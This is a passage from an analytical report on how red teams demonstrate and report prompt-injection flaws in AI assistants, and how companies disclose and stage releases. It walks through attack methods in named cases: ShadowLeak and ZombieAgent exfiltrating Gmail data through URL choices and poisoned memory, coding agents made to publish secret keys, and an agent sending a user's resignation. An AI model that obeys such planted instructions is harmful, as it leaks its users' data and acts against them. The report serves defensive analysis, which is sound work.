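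*Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis, included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy independently and measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could avert it ($d = 0.31$), and such reassurance worked only when the threat was high ($d = 0.71$). Bigsby and Albarracín, by contrast, found that fear appeals had a small effect even without a remedy. Six studies can't settle whether that small effect is real, but both analyses support presenting the threat and the remedy together.

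A red team that only plays its recording is therefore probably less persuasive than one that also presents the fix and evidence for it, such as 60 further attacks in which the confirmation step let nothing out. The team also has to admit that the assistant can still write a false summary. The last row of Bigsby and Albarracín's table is somewhat reassuring on this point, since messages that cast doubt on the remedy did not do significantly worse than messages that ignored it.

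Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better for actions people take once, such as getting a vaccination, than for actions they must repeat. By analogy, it should be easier to get engineers to remove a permission once than to get 300 employees to read every confirmation prompt carefully for years.

The analogy is loose. About 80 per cent of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, and the average effect ranged from 0.55 for cancer to 0.06 for environmental and social concerns. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated bears the risk personally, while a product manager decides for other people and has a launch date to meet. The experiments also compared frightening messages with milder ones or none, so they don't show whether a vivid example persuades people better than a statistic. A team can't use this research to justify showing a recording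 instead of a success rate.

### Warning the owners of vulnerable systems

Some experiments come closer to a security team's situation. Researchers scan the internet for vulnerable systems, warn the owners, and scan again to see who has actually fixed the flaw.

*Hey, You Have A Problem* (Stock, 2016) describes an experiment in notifying the owners of vulnerable websites. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, of which 5.8 per cent reached their recipients. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40 per cent of the time. After a month, 74.5 per cent of the sites were still vulnerable. Where trusted third parties passed on the warnings, people read the reports for 70 sites and fixed 31 of them. From the fifth day, for at least one kind of flaw, people who had read a report were no longer fixing their sites faster than a control group.

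*Make notifications great again* lists some reasons warnings fail: the sender may not find the right person, and that person may distrust, overlook or misunderstand the message. A demonstration in a meeting avoids many of these problems because the audience is in the room and knows the presenter. It is therefore fairer to compare that audience with the owners who read their reports, more than half of whom didn't fix the flaw.

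A better notice can greatly increase patching. Mirian (2023) worked with security staff at the University of California, San Diego, who had trouble getting system administrators to install patches. Their weekly notice didn't name the vulnerabilities, so administrators had to look up the details themselves. The new notices each covered one vulnerability, said what to do and came with a list of the affected machines. Patching rose from 3 to 78 per cent. Mirian compared an old process with a new one, so some of the rise may be due to which vulnerability the notices covered or to the novelty of the change. But the rise is so large that the extra work in the old process was probably a real obstacle.

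The new notices removed some of the administrators' work as well as encouraging them, so this result does not contradict the finding that telling people they can act makes no difference. A red team can also remove work by naming the exact permission to change and supplying a test to confirm the fix.

There is less reason to rely on a particular sender or framing. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of parties to find out which features of a notice matter most. A later paper, *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, still described the results on sender and framing as often inconsistent. It reports a randomised experiment with three senders and three framings on 581 compromised German websites.

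Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, call the repair rates after such warnings "disappointing" and trace the problem partly to owners who have little incentive to act. They studied a stronger measure, which gives the owner a reason to act by cutting off the vulnerable system until it is fixed. A company could apply the same idea to its email assistant by removing the permission to email outsiders until the confirmation step is ready.

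### When an organisation resists a finding

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it. The discussion was mostly about harmful content, such as misinformation, rather than prompt injection, but several interviewees described what managers did after testers had shown that an attack worked.

Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before release. Fixing a basic design flaw at that stage means expensive rework and a delayed launch. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

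Another tester worked on a weather-prediction system. The team got into its back end, paused the sensors that fed the AI and generated fake weather disasters. Managers at first thought the fakes might make entertaining social media promotions, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to the tester, the team then disabled the monitoring features that the attacks needed, and the defenders could not fix the underlying flaw.

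The demonstration did change a decision in that case, but the decision was to end the test. The managers seem to have resisted the finding because they saw what they would lose by accepting it. Since they probably understood and believed it, a clearer recording wouldn't have helped.

A third tester worked on an app that let customers try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of the standards for release on Apple's App Store, which put the company under pressure. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The results probably had more influence because the release depended on another company's standards, so managers couldn't simply acknowledge them and carry on.

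Some organisations aim only to avoid punishment. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company wanted to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, so that regulators would look elsewhere. A demonstration shows that company's leaders that their product is vulnerable, but they want to know whether a competitor's is worse. Red teams may also lack the standing to press their findings. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

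These interviews show that resistance happens, but not how often. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. Most of the accounts came from testers, and a product manager might have described some of the same disputes as reasonable decisions about cost. The recommendation to start red teaming early seems sound either way, because a design is easier to change before developers have built on it.

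### Narrow fixes and doubts about realism

A demonstration convinces people because it is specific, but that specificity can also lead engineers to fix too little. After watching one malicious email succeed, they may block its phrases, rerun the same email and close the finding, even though an attacker can get around the block by rewording the email. The company is then arguably worse off than before the demonstration, because its managers think the problem is fixed.

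A participant in Ren and colleagues' study described a related mistake. A manager assumed that engineers had already fixed any working attack documented online, and so told the red team to use its imagination. Testers who follow that advice will skip the attacks that are easiest for criminals to find.

Showing several attacks with different wording and delivery methods makes a narrow fix less tempting. If an email, an invitation and a shared file can all make the assistant send out the record, engineers are less likely to blame a particular phrase and have more reason to look at the sending tool, which all three attacks used.

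Engineers can also dismiss a demonstration as contrived, objecting that no employee has the test account's permissions or that no outsider would know what to write. Such objections are sometimes right, so the red team shouldn't treat them all as excuses. Before the test, it can ask the product's owners which account, settings and outcome would convince them, and write down the answers. If the owners later reject the result, they will have to explain what was wrong with the conditions they chose. The agreement also stops the red team from choosing an unrealistically easy target.

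### The normalisation of deviance

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

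Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applies the idea in its title to companies that gradually come to rely too much on language model output, especially in agents. Rehberger treats a model as an untrusted component, so other software must check permissions and clean up the model's output before anything acts on it. A company that skips these steps may suffer no visible harm for months. It then sees less reason to add them to its next product, which may have more dangerous permissions.

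Demonstrations may even contribute to this. Researchers publish an attack, the company patches it, no customer reports a loss, and after a few rounds responding to a new demonstration looks like routine maintenance. Willison (2025), in a link post also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

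The history of SQL injection somewhat supports that worry. David C writes that these attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, and that it took years of breaches and data leaks to bring better defaults. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, but thanks Rehberger for discussions in the post, so this view isn't wholly independent.

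The best reply is that a company learns something about the risk by using an assistant for two years without a known theft. It may reasonably keep a useful product whose remaining risk it has examined and accepted. On this view, Rehberger's comparison fits companies that ignore their own rules but not those that openly decide a rule is too burdensome.

How much a quiet record proves depends on whether the company would have noticed a theft. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack succeeds, $q$ the chance that the company notices a successful one, and $k$ the number of attacks in a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a year with no known theft is

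$$P = (1 - sq)^k.$$

In the email example, the attack worked in 11 of 20 trials, so $s$ is about 0.55. Suppose five such emails arrive in a year. If the company would notice 90 per cent of thefts, it has only a 3 per cent chance of noticing none that year. Noticing none would then be good evidence that fewer attacks arrived or that they work less well than the trials suggested. If the company would notice only 10 per cent of thefts, it has a 75 per cent chance of noticing none, so it would learn very little from a year without a noticed theft.

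The reply is therefore fairly strong for harms that people notice, such as deleted files or unexpected payments, but weak for a theft in which the employee still gets a normal summary. A lack of reported attacks may also mean only that attackers haven't tried yet, and they could start at any time.

### When a vivid case exaggerates a rare risk

A demonstration can also frighten people too much. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An executive who has just seen a payroll record leaked in a demonstration may overestimate how often such leaks will happen.

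The trials measured how often the attack works once someone sends the email. If the company receives one such email a month and 55 per cent succeed, it can expect six or seven thefts a year. If it receives one every ten years, it can expect a theft about every 18 years. The recording would look the same in both cases, and there are no published counts of targeted emails that the company could use to judge which rate is closer to the truth.

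Fear can lead executives to shut down a useful assistant when removing one tool would have been enough, or to spend money that would have prevented more harm elsewhere. Researchers who study fear appeals count a message as effective if people move towards the recommended action, whether or not that action is wise, so their findings don't help to prevent these mistakes. A vendor could use the same recording to sell a filter that claims to stop all prompt injection.

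The company can often decide without knowing the exact frequency of attacks. Suppose the confirmation step costs £20,000, a payroll leak would cost £500,000, and the step would prevent every such leak. It pays for itself in a year if it prevents at least 0.04 expected leaks:

$$\frac{20{,}000}{500{,}000} = 0.04, \qquad \frac{0.04}{0.55} \approx 0.07 \text{ attacks a year.}$$

Executives then have to judge only whether attacks are likely to happen more than about once every 14 years. With the same demonstration, a £2 million fix would be justified only if more than seven attacks a year were likely.

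### What to present with a demonstration

Reporting an attack's success rate keeps the audience from generalising from a single success. The team should give the rate with the result of the control run and the number of payloads that failed, and remind the audience that the rate isn't the yearly chance of a breach.

The scope describes where the rate applies by listing the accounts, settings, permissions and version in the test, and anything similar that the team left out. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or assess collections of test attacks, and conclude in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that such work tends to overlook who uses a system and in what context.

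Of the things a team might add to a demonstration, a fix has the best support. The fear-appeal research suggests that the team should include evidence that the fix works, and the San Diego notices suggest that the team should leave engineers as little to look up as possible. Where possible, the team should propose a single change to the product rather than a new habit for every user. It should also say which harms would remain after the change.

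Finally, the red team should name who will decide, the options and a deadline, and say what will happen if the deadline passes without a decision. For example, the assistant could lose its permission to email outsiders unless the head of product signs a decision by Friday to keep it. The red team can't impose this rule by itself, so senior managers need to agree to it before there is a finding to argue about.

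If the head of product keeps the permission, the signed decision should give the reason, an expiry date and the evidence that would justify reconsidering it. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can become normal practice, as Rehberger fears. The record also lets later managers see that somebody weighed the risk, which they couldn't tell just from a year without incidents.

No trial has tested these additions together, and some may make a demonstration less persuasive. An executive who learns that 49 payloads failed before one worked may worry less about the attack, and will sometimes be right to.

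## How findings are reported to vendors and the public

An outside researcher who finds a flaw in ChatGPT has to report it to the vendor, while the company's own red team can take it straight to the head of product. The people at risk learn of the researcher's finding only if somebody then tells the public. The software industry has procedures for reporting flaws to vendors and disclosing them to the public, but it designed them for flaws in ordinary code.

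### Disclosure, bounties, identifiers and scores

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it and only then publishes the details. Many vendors also pay a bug bounty, a reward for reports that meet their published rules. They often use platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne to receive and check the reports.

A confirmed flaw may then receive a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The entry usually lists the affected versions of a product, so a company can use a scanner to check its installed software against the catalogue. Some flaws never get a number. According to *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), this can happen because nobody recognised the flaw's importance, the vendor didn't confirm it, or the vendor keeps its own database.

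The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. One example is a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, made public in June 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the agent could fetch anything from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. An attacker who got planted text into the agent's context could make it fetch files from the attacker's own pages there. Hugging Face counts such fetches as downloads, so the attacker could use the counts to extract data.

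To score a flaw under version 3.1 of CVSS, a rater judges how an attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to take part, and what it damages. Each judgement has a fixed value. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives a draft rating of network access (0.85), high complexity (0.44), no privileges (0.85), user involvement (0.62) and a serious loss of confidentiality (0.56):

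$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 \approx 1.62, \qquad 6.42 \times 0.56 \approx 3.60.$$

The sum is 5.22, which CVSS rounds up to 5.3. If the rater had judged the complexity low (0.77), the score would have been 6.5.

Version 4 uses a different calculation, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists 6.0 for the same flaw. The gap between versions can be much larger. *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists a flaw in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI at 10.0 under version 4 and 7.8 under version 3. Even a score of 10 isn't evidence that anyone has used a flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA from the day of publication records no exploitation of the Gemini CLI flaw.

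### Why prompt injection fits badly

An ordinary exploit often works every time on a vulnerable version, while a prompt injection may work on one attempt in five. CVSS has no field for a success rate. A rater can record an unreliable attack as having high complexity, but an attack that works 5 per cent of the time then gets the same value as one that works 40 per cent.

Bounty programmes have to decide how reliably an attack must work to qualify. Under the safety bounty that OpenAI introduced in March 2026, an injection through a third party's text qualifies only if the harmful behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This gives staff a clear test, but it excludes attacks that rarely work on any one person yet become dangerous when sent to thousands.

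Chance also affects borderline reports. Suppose an attack's true success rate is 55 per cent, as in the trials of the invented email assistant. If the vendor's staff try it five times, there is a 41 per cent chance that fewer than half of the attempts succeed. With 20 attempts, the chance is still 25 per cent. This is a good reason for researchers to submit the results of all their trials and for vendors to run more than a few.

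CVE entries are a poor fit for a weakness that many products share. A model's tendency to follow planted text affects every application built on it, and the problem doesn't end at a particular version number. The Claude Code entry avoids this difficulty because it describes an overly broad permission, which Anthropic could correct in a new version. The attack also depended on the model following the planted text, but the update didn't have to change that. CVE entries seem to work well for faulty limits around a model like this one.

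### From ShadowLeak to ZombieAgent

A vendor can also fix the reported attack and leave another route open, as happened with two attacks on ChatGPT. The security company Radware reported the first, ShadowLeak, to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. It affected people who had connected their Gmail account to Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent for long research tasks. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent add private data to a web address and then open that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

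ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August. OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI sought to prevent such attacks by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them.

OpenAI's rule blocked the original method, which sent the stolen data in the altered part of the address. But ChatGPT could still choose which addresses to open and in what order. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the new attack supplied many complete addresses and used ChatGPT's choices among them to spell out the data. Each choice among $N$ addresses can reveal up to $\log_2 N$ bits.

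Radware also got around a rule that stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. A shared file could therefore plant a lasting instruction in memory that made ChatGPT fetch the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it whenever the user sent a message.

| Date | What happened with ZombieAgent |
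|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | Radware reports it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, which asks for more details |
| 27 September | Radware supplies the details |
| 29 September | Radware sends a stronger version and claims a 100 per cent success rate |
| 30 September | Bugcrowd reproduces the attack and forwards the report to OpenAI |
| 28 October | Bugcrowd contacts OpenAI again after Radware asks for news |
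| 16 December | OpenAI fixes the flaw |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes its account |

Radware reported the bypass only 23 days after hearing that OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak, and the second fix took 81 days. Radware doesn't say how many trials its 100 per cent figure is based on, though Bugcrowd independently reproduced the attack. Coordinated disclosure served its basic purpose, because the details of each attack stayed private until OpenAI had blocked it.

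Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI then restricted the agent from opening links that came from emails, except some publicly known ones. This rule is stronger than the previous one because it limits where data can go, whatever form the address takes. But Radware had also planted instructions in shared files, which a rule about emails wouldn't cover. OpenAI may have dealt with those separately. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* calls the pattern of fixes and bypasses "a vicious cycle" and says Radware needed only modest effort to revive ShadowLeak.

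### Three coding agents and no advisory

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes an attack that worked on three vendors' coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three run on GitHub and read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change. They also had access to the project's secret keys. Planted text made each agent publish keys on GitHub, where the attacker could read them.

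Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 and paid a $100 bounty. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, a public notice describing a flaw and its remedy. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* made the same claim.

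The claim appears to be correct as of April 2026. Guan's account gives the vendors' replies and the payment for every finding but no CVE number. The two news reports aren't fully independent support, since both rely heavily on Guan. The CVE entries that Claude Code and Gemini CLI received in June don't contradict the claim, because they describe different flaws, and MITRE credits the Gemini one to two other researchers. The Next Web's headline that the vendors "kept quiet" is a little unfair to Anthropic, which updated the security section of its documentation.

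A missing advisory matters most to projects that don't update their tools automatically. Guan told Lyons that some users were definitely on vulnerable versions. Their scanners can't flag a flaw that isn't in the catalogue. Not every project was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. An advisory could have listed the settings that removed that protection.

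The fixes were also narrow. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that, according to Guan, Anthropic had blocked one command and Google had added warnings to the system prompt, but both agents kept their other tools. Guan thought the attack on Claude would still work in principle with a new payload, but hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix.

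### What counts as a vulnerability

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives practical reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the company's programme. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their harm hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it's hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be no limit to their number.

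Google separates vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from what it calls abuse risks. In Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an abuse risk is a feature that can do unexpected damage when misused, and the remedy is often to keep the feature and add protections. A calendar assistant that reads invitations could fit either description.

Some prompt injections still qualify under these distinctions. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. OpenAI likewise requires a victim other than the attacker. It says its safety bounty covers issues "outside conventional security vulnerabilities" that still pose real risks, so it can pay a researcher without calling the finding a vulnerability.

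The coding agents are a harder case because outsiders could steal real keys. Anthropic replied that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the Copilot report, saying that the issue was known and posed no significant security risk, and that staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan answered with an extract from Copilot's code, which filtered secrets out of the environment where the agent ran commands, evidently to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but called the problem a known "architectural limitation".

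A commentary republished by ThreatCluster criticizes AI companies for marketing their products as powerful security tools, then describing flaws in them as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk", though it acknowledges that vendors can't really fix prompt injection. Guan objects more specifically that an agent that reviews code has to read outsiders' text, but doesn't have to run arbitrary commands or hold keys it never uses. Guan compares the agent to an intern, who wouldn't receive production credentials just to sort bug reports.

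Google's argument about endless variants is strong for wording, because a vendor that treated every new phrasing as a separate vulnerability would never finish paying for them. It is much weaker for permissions, because the vendor chooses them and can list them all. A vendor that calls a risk "by design" is also leaving customers to manage it, which they can't do unless they know about it. If anything, the vendors' position strengthens the case for an advisory.

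### What makes a report usable

GitHub's first reply shows how a report can fail because its reader can't make the attack work. This is common with ordinary software. Dang and colleagues collected 470,921 public proof-of-concept reports from 13 databases and randomly picked 150 vulnerabilities that had at least one report. Ten people with more than three years' security experience worked in two groups, and each group tried to reproduce all 150, at first using only the information in the reports.

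The researchers first reproduced 42 of the 150 vulnerabilities, or 28 per cent. They then filled gaps from other reports on the same flaw, used language models to suggest missing details and diagnose errors, and adapted old code to newer systems, which brought the total to 118. They couldn't reproduce the other 32, mostly because they couldn't recreate the vulnerable set-up. Often the old version was no longer available or the software was closed-source.

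The team succeeded at once more often when the report included code that triggered the flaw (34 of 83 cases) than when it described steps for a person to carry out (8 of 67). Attempts that relied on described steps also took longer, averaging 5.5 hours compared with 3, excluding set-up. Dang and colleagues suggest that people who write steps assume readers know the system and leave out details.

Across the collection, 81.6 per cent of reports gave the software version and 72.3 per cent the platform, but only 58.0 per cent gave the steps that triggered the flaw, and 0.8 per cent described how to tell that the attack had worked. Templates seem to make reports more complete. Reports on Bugzilla, which requires people to fill in set fields, contained 80.5 per cent of the expected items on average, compared with 22.7 per cent for those on Openwall, which accepts any format.

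The study covered conventional flaws from 2003 to 2024, so its percentages don't apply to prompt injection, though the obstacles probably do. Some are worse for prompt injection, because nobody outside the vendor can restore an old version of a hosted model. A report of an email that makes an assistant leak data is also more like the reports that describe steps than those that include code to run.

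A usable report on an injection therefore needs the same details that the engineers received about the invented email assistant, from the account's permissions to the sign that the attack worked. These include the number of attempts and successes, which a report on ordinary software can usually omit. If the researcher controls the software, they can supply a test environment so that the reader doesn't have to rebuild it. For a hosted product, dated recordings and logs are the nearest substitute. A vendor could require most of these details in its submission form.

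### What users and customers hear

Public messages about these flaws vary in how much they help a reader to act.

| Message | Example | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| National warning | ThaiCERT on ShadowLeak | Understand the attack and learn that OpenAI has already patched it |
| Documentation | Anthropic's security section for its review tool | Choose safer settings, provided they read it again after the change |
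| CVE advisory | OSV on the Claude Code flaw | Check the installed version and update if it is older than 2.1.163 |
| Practical notice | BeyondMachines on ZombieAgent | Change settings and limit the agent's access |
| Branded announcement | Radware on ZombieAgent | Recognise the name and ask the vendor about it |

For software that people install themselves, the CVE advisory is the most useful kind of report because an administrator can act on it without understanding the attack. Its severity score can still mislead when others misquote it. The security company Intruder collects social media posts beside the entry for the Claude Code flaw. One post calls the flaw "CVSS 10", although its published scores were 6.0 and 5.3. An administrator who believed the post might have put off a more urgent update.

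Users of a hosted product such as ChatGPT have nothing to install, but BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* advises teams to limit the data their agents can reach, switch off memory if they don't need it, and require human review before an agent acts on someone's behalf. These steps would also reduce the harm from future attacks, whatever route they take.

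Press coverage of the same flaw was less practical. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* described the attacks and gave the date of the fix, but its only guidance was a link to a list of antivirus programs. Antivirus software on a user's computer couldn't have stopped data from leaving OpenAI's servers. Radware's (2026) announcement warned of a "worm-like attack campaign inside organizations", though the company had shown how an attack could spread and had not shown that one was spreading. Its technical post also invited readers to try its protection for AI agents.

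Errors can grow as other outlets summarise such announcements. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that data theft "had already occurred" before the patch, but Radware's account describes only demonstrations. A reader of the OECD entry might look for a breach that never happened, and a researcher might count it as a real attack.

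If a flaw has no CVE number, a branded name such as ZombieAgent may be the only way for customers to search for it or ask a vendor about it. But the name covers only one set of attacks, and customers could take "ZombieAgent is fixed" to mean that the vendor has blocked every attack that uses a planted email.

A notice to ordinary users can leave out both the name and the score. After adding its confirmation step, the invented company could send this to the 300 people in its pilot:

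> Until this Monday, an email from a stranger could make the assistant send your messages outside the company. We found no sign in our logs that this happened, but the logs may be incomplete. The assistant now asks you before it emails anyone outside the company. If it asks about a message you didn't request, we ask you to decline and tell the security team. A stranger's email can still make the assistant summarise your inbox wrongly, so we recommend opening the original before you act on anything important.

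## How new AI features are tested and released in stages

The invented company had to write to 300 people because it had given all of them an assistant that could already email anyone. If it had first given the sending tool to only ten of them, the red team could have found the same flaw with 290 fewer people exposed. In a staged release, a company extends a feature to larger groups or gives it wider permissions in steps, and takes each step only after meeting conditions set in advance.

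Staged release suits features exposed to prompt injection because nobody can remove the risk. No test can show that a model will never follow planted text, so a company that waits for proof will never release an agent. If it releases the agent to everybody at once, it will learn how often real attacks succeed only as users are harmed. In a staged release, the company assumes that some attacks will succeed, and limits whom they can reach and what they can take while it gathers evidence. In a pilot of 1,000 people, for example, even a payload that works on everyone can reach at most 1,000 inboxes.

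### More users or more permissions

A company can widen a release by adding users or by adding permissions. Suppose each of $N$ users receives $a$ planted emails a year, a share $s$ of those emails succeed, and each success costs $L$. The expected yearly loss is

$$N \times a \times s \times L.$$

With 1,000 users, one planted email per user every ten years and a 2 per cent success rate, the company can expect two successful attacks a year. With 100,000 users, it can expect 200. If the company instead gives the first 1,000 users a sending tool, the expected number may stay at two, but each attack can leak private messages rather than only falsify a summary. Attackers would also have more to gain, so $a$ might rise.

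Evidence from a small group of users mostly applies to a larger group with the same permissions, but not to a new permission. If 100,000 people use an assistant for a year only to read email, the company learns almost nothing about the risk of letting it send email, because no attack could have made it send anything. A new permission should therefore go back to design review, however many people already use the product. The company can usually release the existing version to a larger group, unless that group has more sensitive data, as a hospital would.

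Changing one thing at a time also makes problems easier to trace. If a company adds users and removes approval steps in the same week, and alarms then become more frequent, it can't easily tell which change caused the increase.

### Seven stages with conditions

Suppose the invented company starts again, this time planning to sell its email assistant to other firms. It might use the sequence below. The figures are examples, and a company with more to lose would choose stricter ones.

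| Stage | Condition for entering | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | A written list of what the assistant reads, who can write to it and what it can do | For each unacceptable outcome, ordinary code prevents it or the owner has signed for the risk |
| Tests on invented data | A signed design | The assistant completes 90 per cent of ordinary tasks, and the shut-off works |
| Red-team exercise | A fixed version with full logs | The version meets a numerical condition, and engineers have retested every serious fix |
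| Staff use | Staff know the risks and how to report them | Four weeks in which the team can explain every message the assistant sent |
| Volunteer pilot | Volunteers have read a plain notice and agreed | Eight weeks with every alarm investigated and no serious one unresolved |
| Release, off by default | Customers' administrators have working controls | Alarm and approval rates stay within the pilot's range as use grows |
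| General release | A senior manager signs for the residual risk, with a review date | None, but a new model, tool or kind of data returns to an earlier stage |

The red-team exercise should take place before the assistant handles anyone's real email. The invented company got the order wrong, since 300 employees were using the assistant on their own email before the red team attacked it.

Each stage also needs limits on what an attack could reach and a named person who answers for it.

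| Stage | Data | Tools | Approvals | Logs | Owner | Shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | None | None | None | Decisions and reasons | Head of product | Reject the design |
| Invented data | Invented mailboxes | Proposed tools on a simulated mail server | Scripted answers | Everything | Lead engineer | Stop the test server |
| Red team | Invented mailboxes with marked records | The same, plus the team's own outside mailbox | Test users answer | Everything, in a restricted folder | Head of security | Red-team leader ends the exercise |
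| Staff use | Staff email, except payroll, legal and health | Only those under trial | Every outgoing message | Tool calls and approvals, plus full text for 30 days | Head of product | Security staff on call remove a tool for everyone |
| Volunteer pilot | Folders that volunteers choose | The same | Every outgoing message | Tool calls, approvals and alarms | Head of product | The same, plus each volunteer's own switch |
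| Off by default | Email of customers who switch it on | Those the customer's administrator allows | Every message to an outside address | The same | Head of product | The same, plus the administrator's switch |
| General release | Customers' email, except folders they exclude | Those that have passed every stage | Every message to an outside address | The same | The manager who signed | All of these, with a drill every quarter |

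From the staff-use stage onwards, the owner and the person who can shut the assistant off are different people. The head of product has a launch date to meet, and security staff shouldn't need that person's agreement to shut the assistant off at two in the morning.

### An assistant that reads, then drafts, then sends

The company can divide the assistant into three versions and move each through the stages separately.

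The first version only reads and answers questions, but it could leak data. The EchoLeak attack took data out of an assistant through the address of an image in its answer, so the company has the application strip external links and images from every answer. A planted email can still falsify a summary, and the volunteers' notice should include this risk.

The second version adds one tool, which saves a reply in the Drafts folder. An attacker's email could now lead the model to put private text or a stranger's address into a draft, and a hurried user might send it. The application can fill in the recipient from the message the user chose to answer, so the model never picks an address, but the user still has to read the text before sending it.

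OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates why drafting and sending should be separate permissions. OpenAI's automated attacker put a malicious email in the inbox of a test user of Atlas, OpenAI's browser. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. If the agent had only been able to save drafts, the user would have found the resignation unsent in the drafts folder.

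The third version can send messages. At first, the confirmation step from the company's earlier pilot applies to every message, including those to colleagues. Letting the assistant message colleagues without confirmation would be a fourth version with its own review, because an email worm like the one Greshake et al. built could then spread.

The versions overlap in time:

| Month | Reading | Drafting | Sending |
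|---|---|---|---|
| February | Staff use | Invented data | Design review |
| May | Volunteer pilot | Staff use | Red-team exercise |
| September | Off by default | Volunteer pilot | Staff use |

Customers get something useful in September, although the riskiest tool has not left the building.

### A numerical condition and what it misses

A condition such as "the red team is satisfied" is easy to relax when a launch date approaches. Numbers are harder to relax if the company writes them down before the test. For the sending version, it might write:

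The sending version may go to volunteers if it meets three conditions. Professional red-teamers who know its safeguards make 50 attempts at each of 60 scenarios, and no marked record may leave a test account without the user's confirmation. Test users must decline at least 95 per cent of the confirmation requests that planted emails trigger. The assistant must still complete at least 90 per cent of ordinary tasks.

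This is fairly demanding, but a version that meets it could still leak a lot of email. In the invented team's rerun, 26 of 60 trials ended in a confirmation request. If users approve 5 per cent of such requests, the share of planted emails that succeed is

$$\frac{26}{60} \times 0.05 \approx 0.022.$$

An attacker who sent one such email to each of 1,000 volunteers could expect about 22 thefts. The 5 per cent approval rate is also optimistic, because test users know they are in a test. Participants in the study of agents that overreach approved about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw. At that rate, the attacker could expect about 175 thefts.

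The company can also use this calculation to choose the size of the next group. If it could tolerate one theft from a mass mailing of this kind, it should start with no more than about 46 volunteers. To stay within that limit with 1,000 volunteers, it would have to make the assistant attempt fewer bad messages or get people to decline more of them.

Other gaps are harder to quantify. The condition treats a stolen lunch menu and a stolen payroll file alike unless the scenarios concentrate on serious harm. It doesn't cover attacks outside the 60 scenarios, and it stops applying when the supplier changes the model. If engineers train the assistant on the attacks used in the release test, its score will improve more than its resistance to new attacks, so the red team should withhold some attacks.

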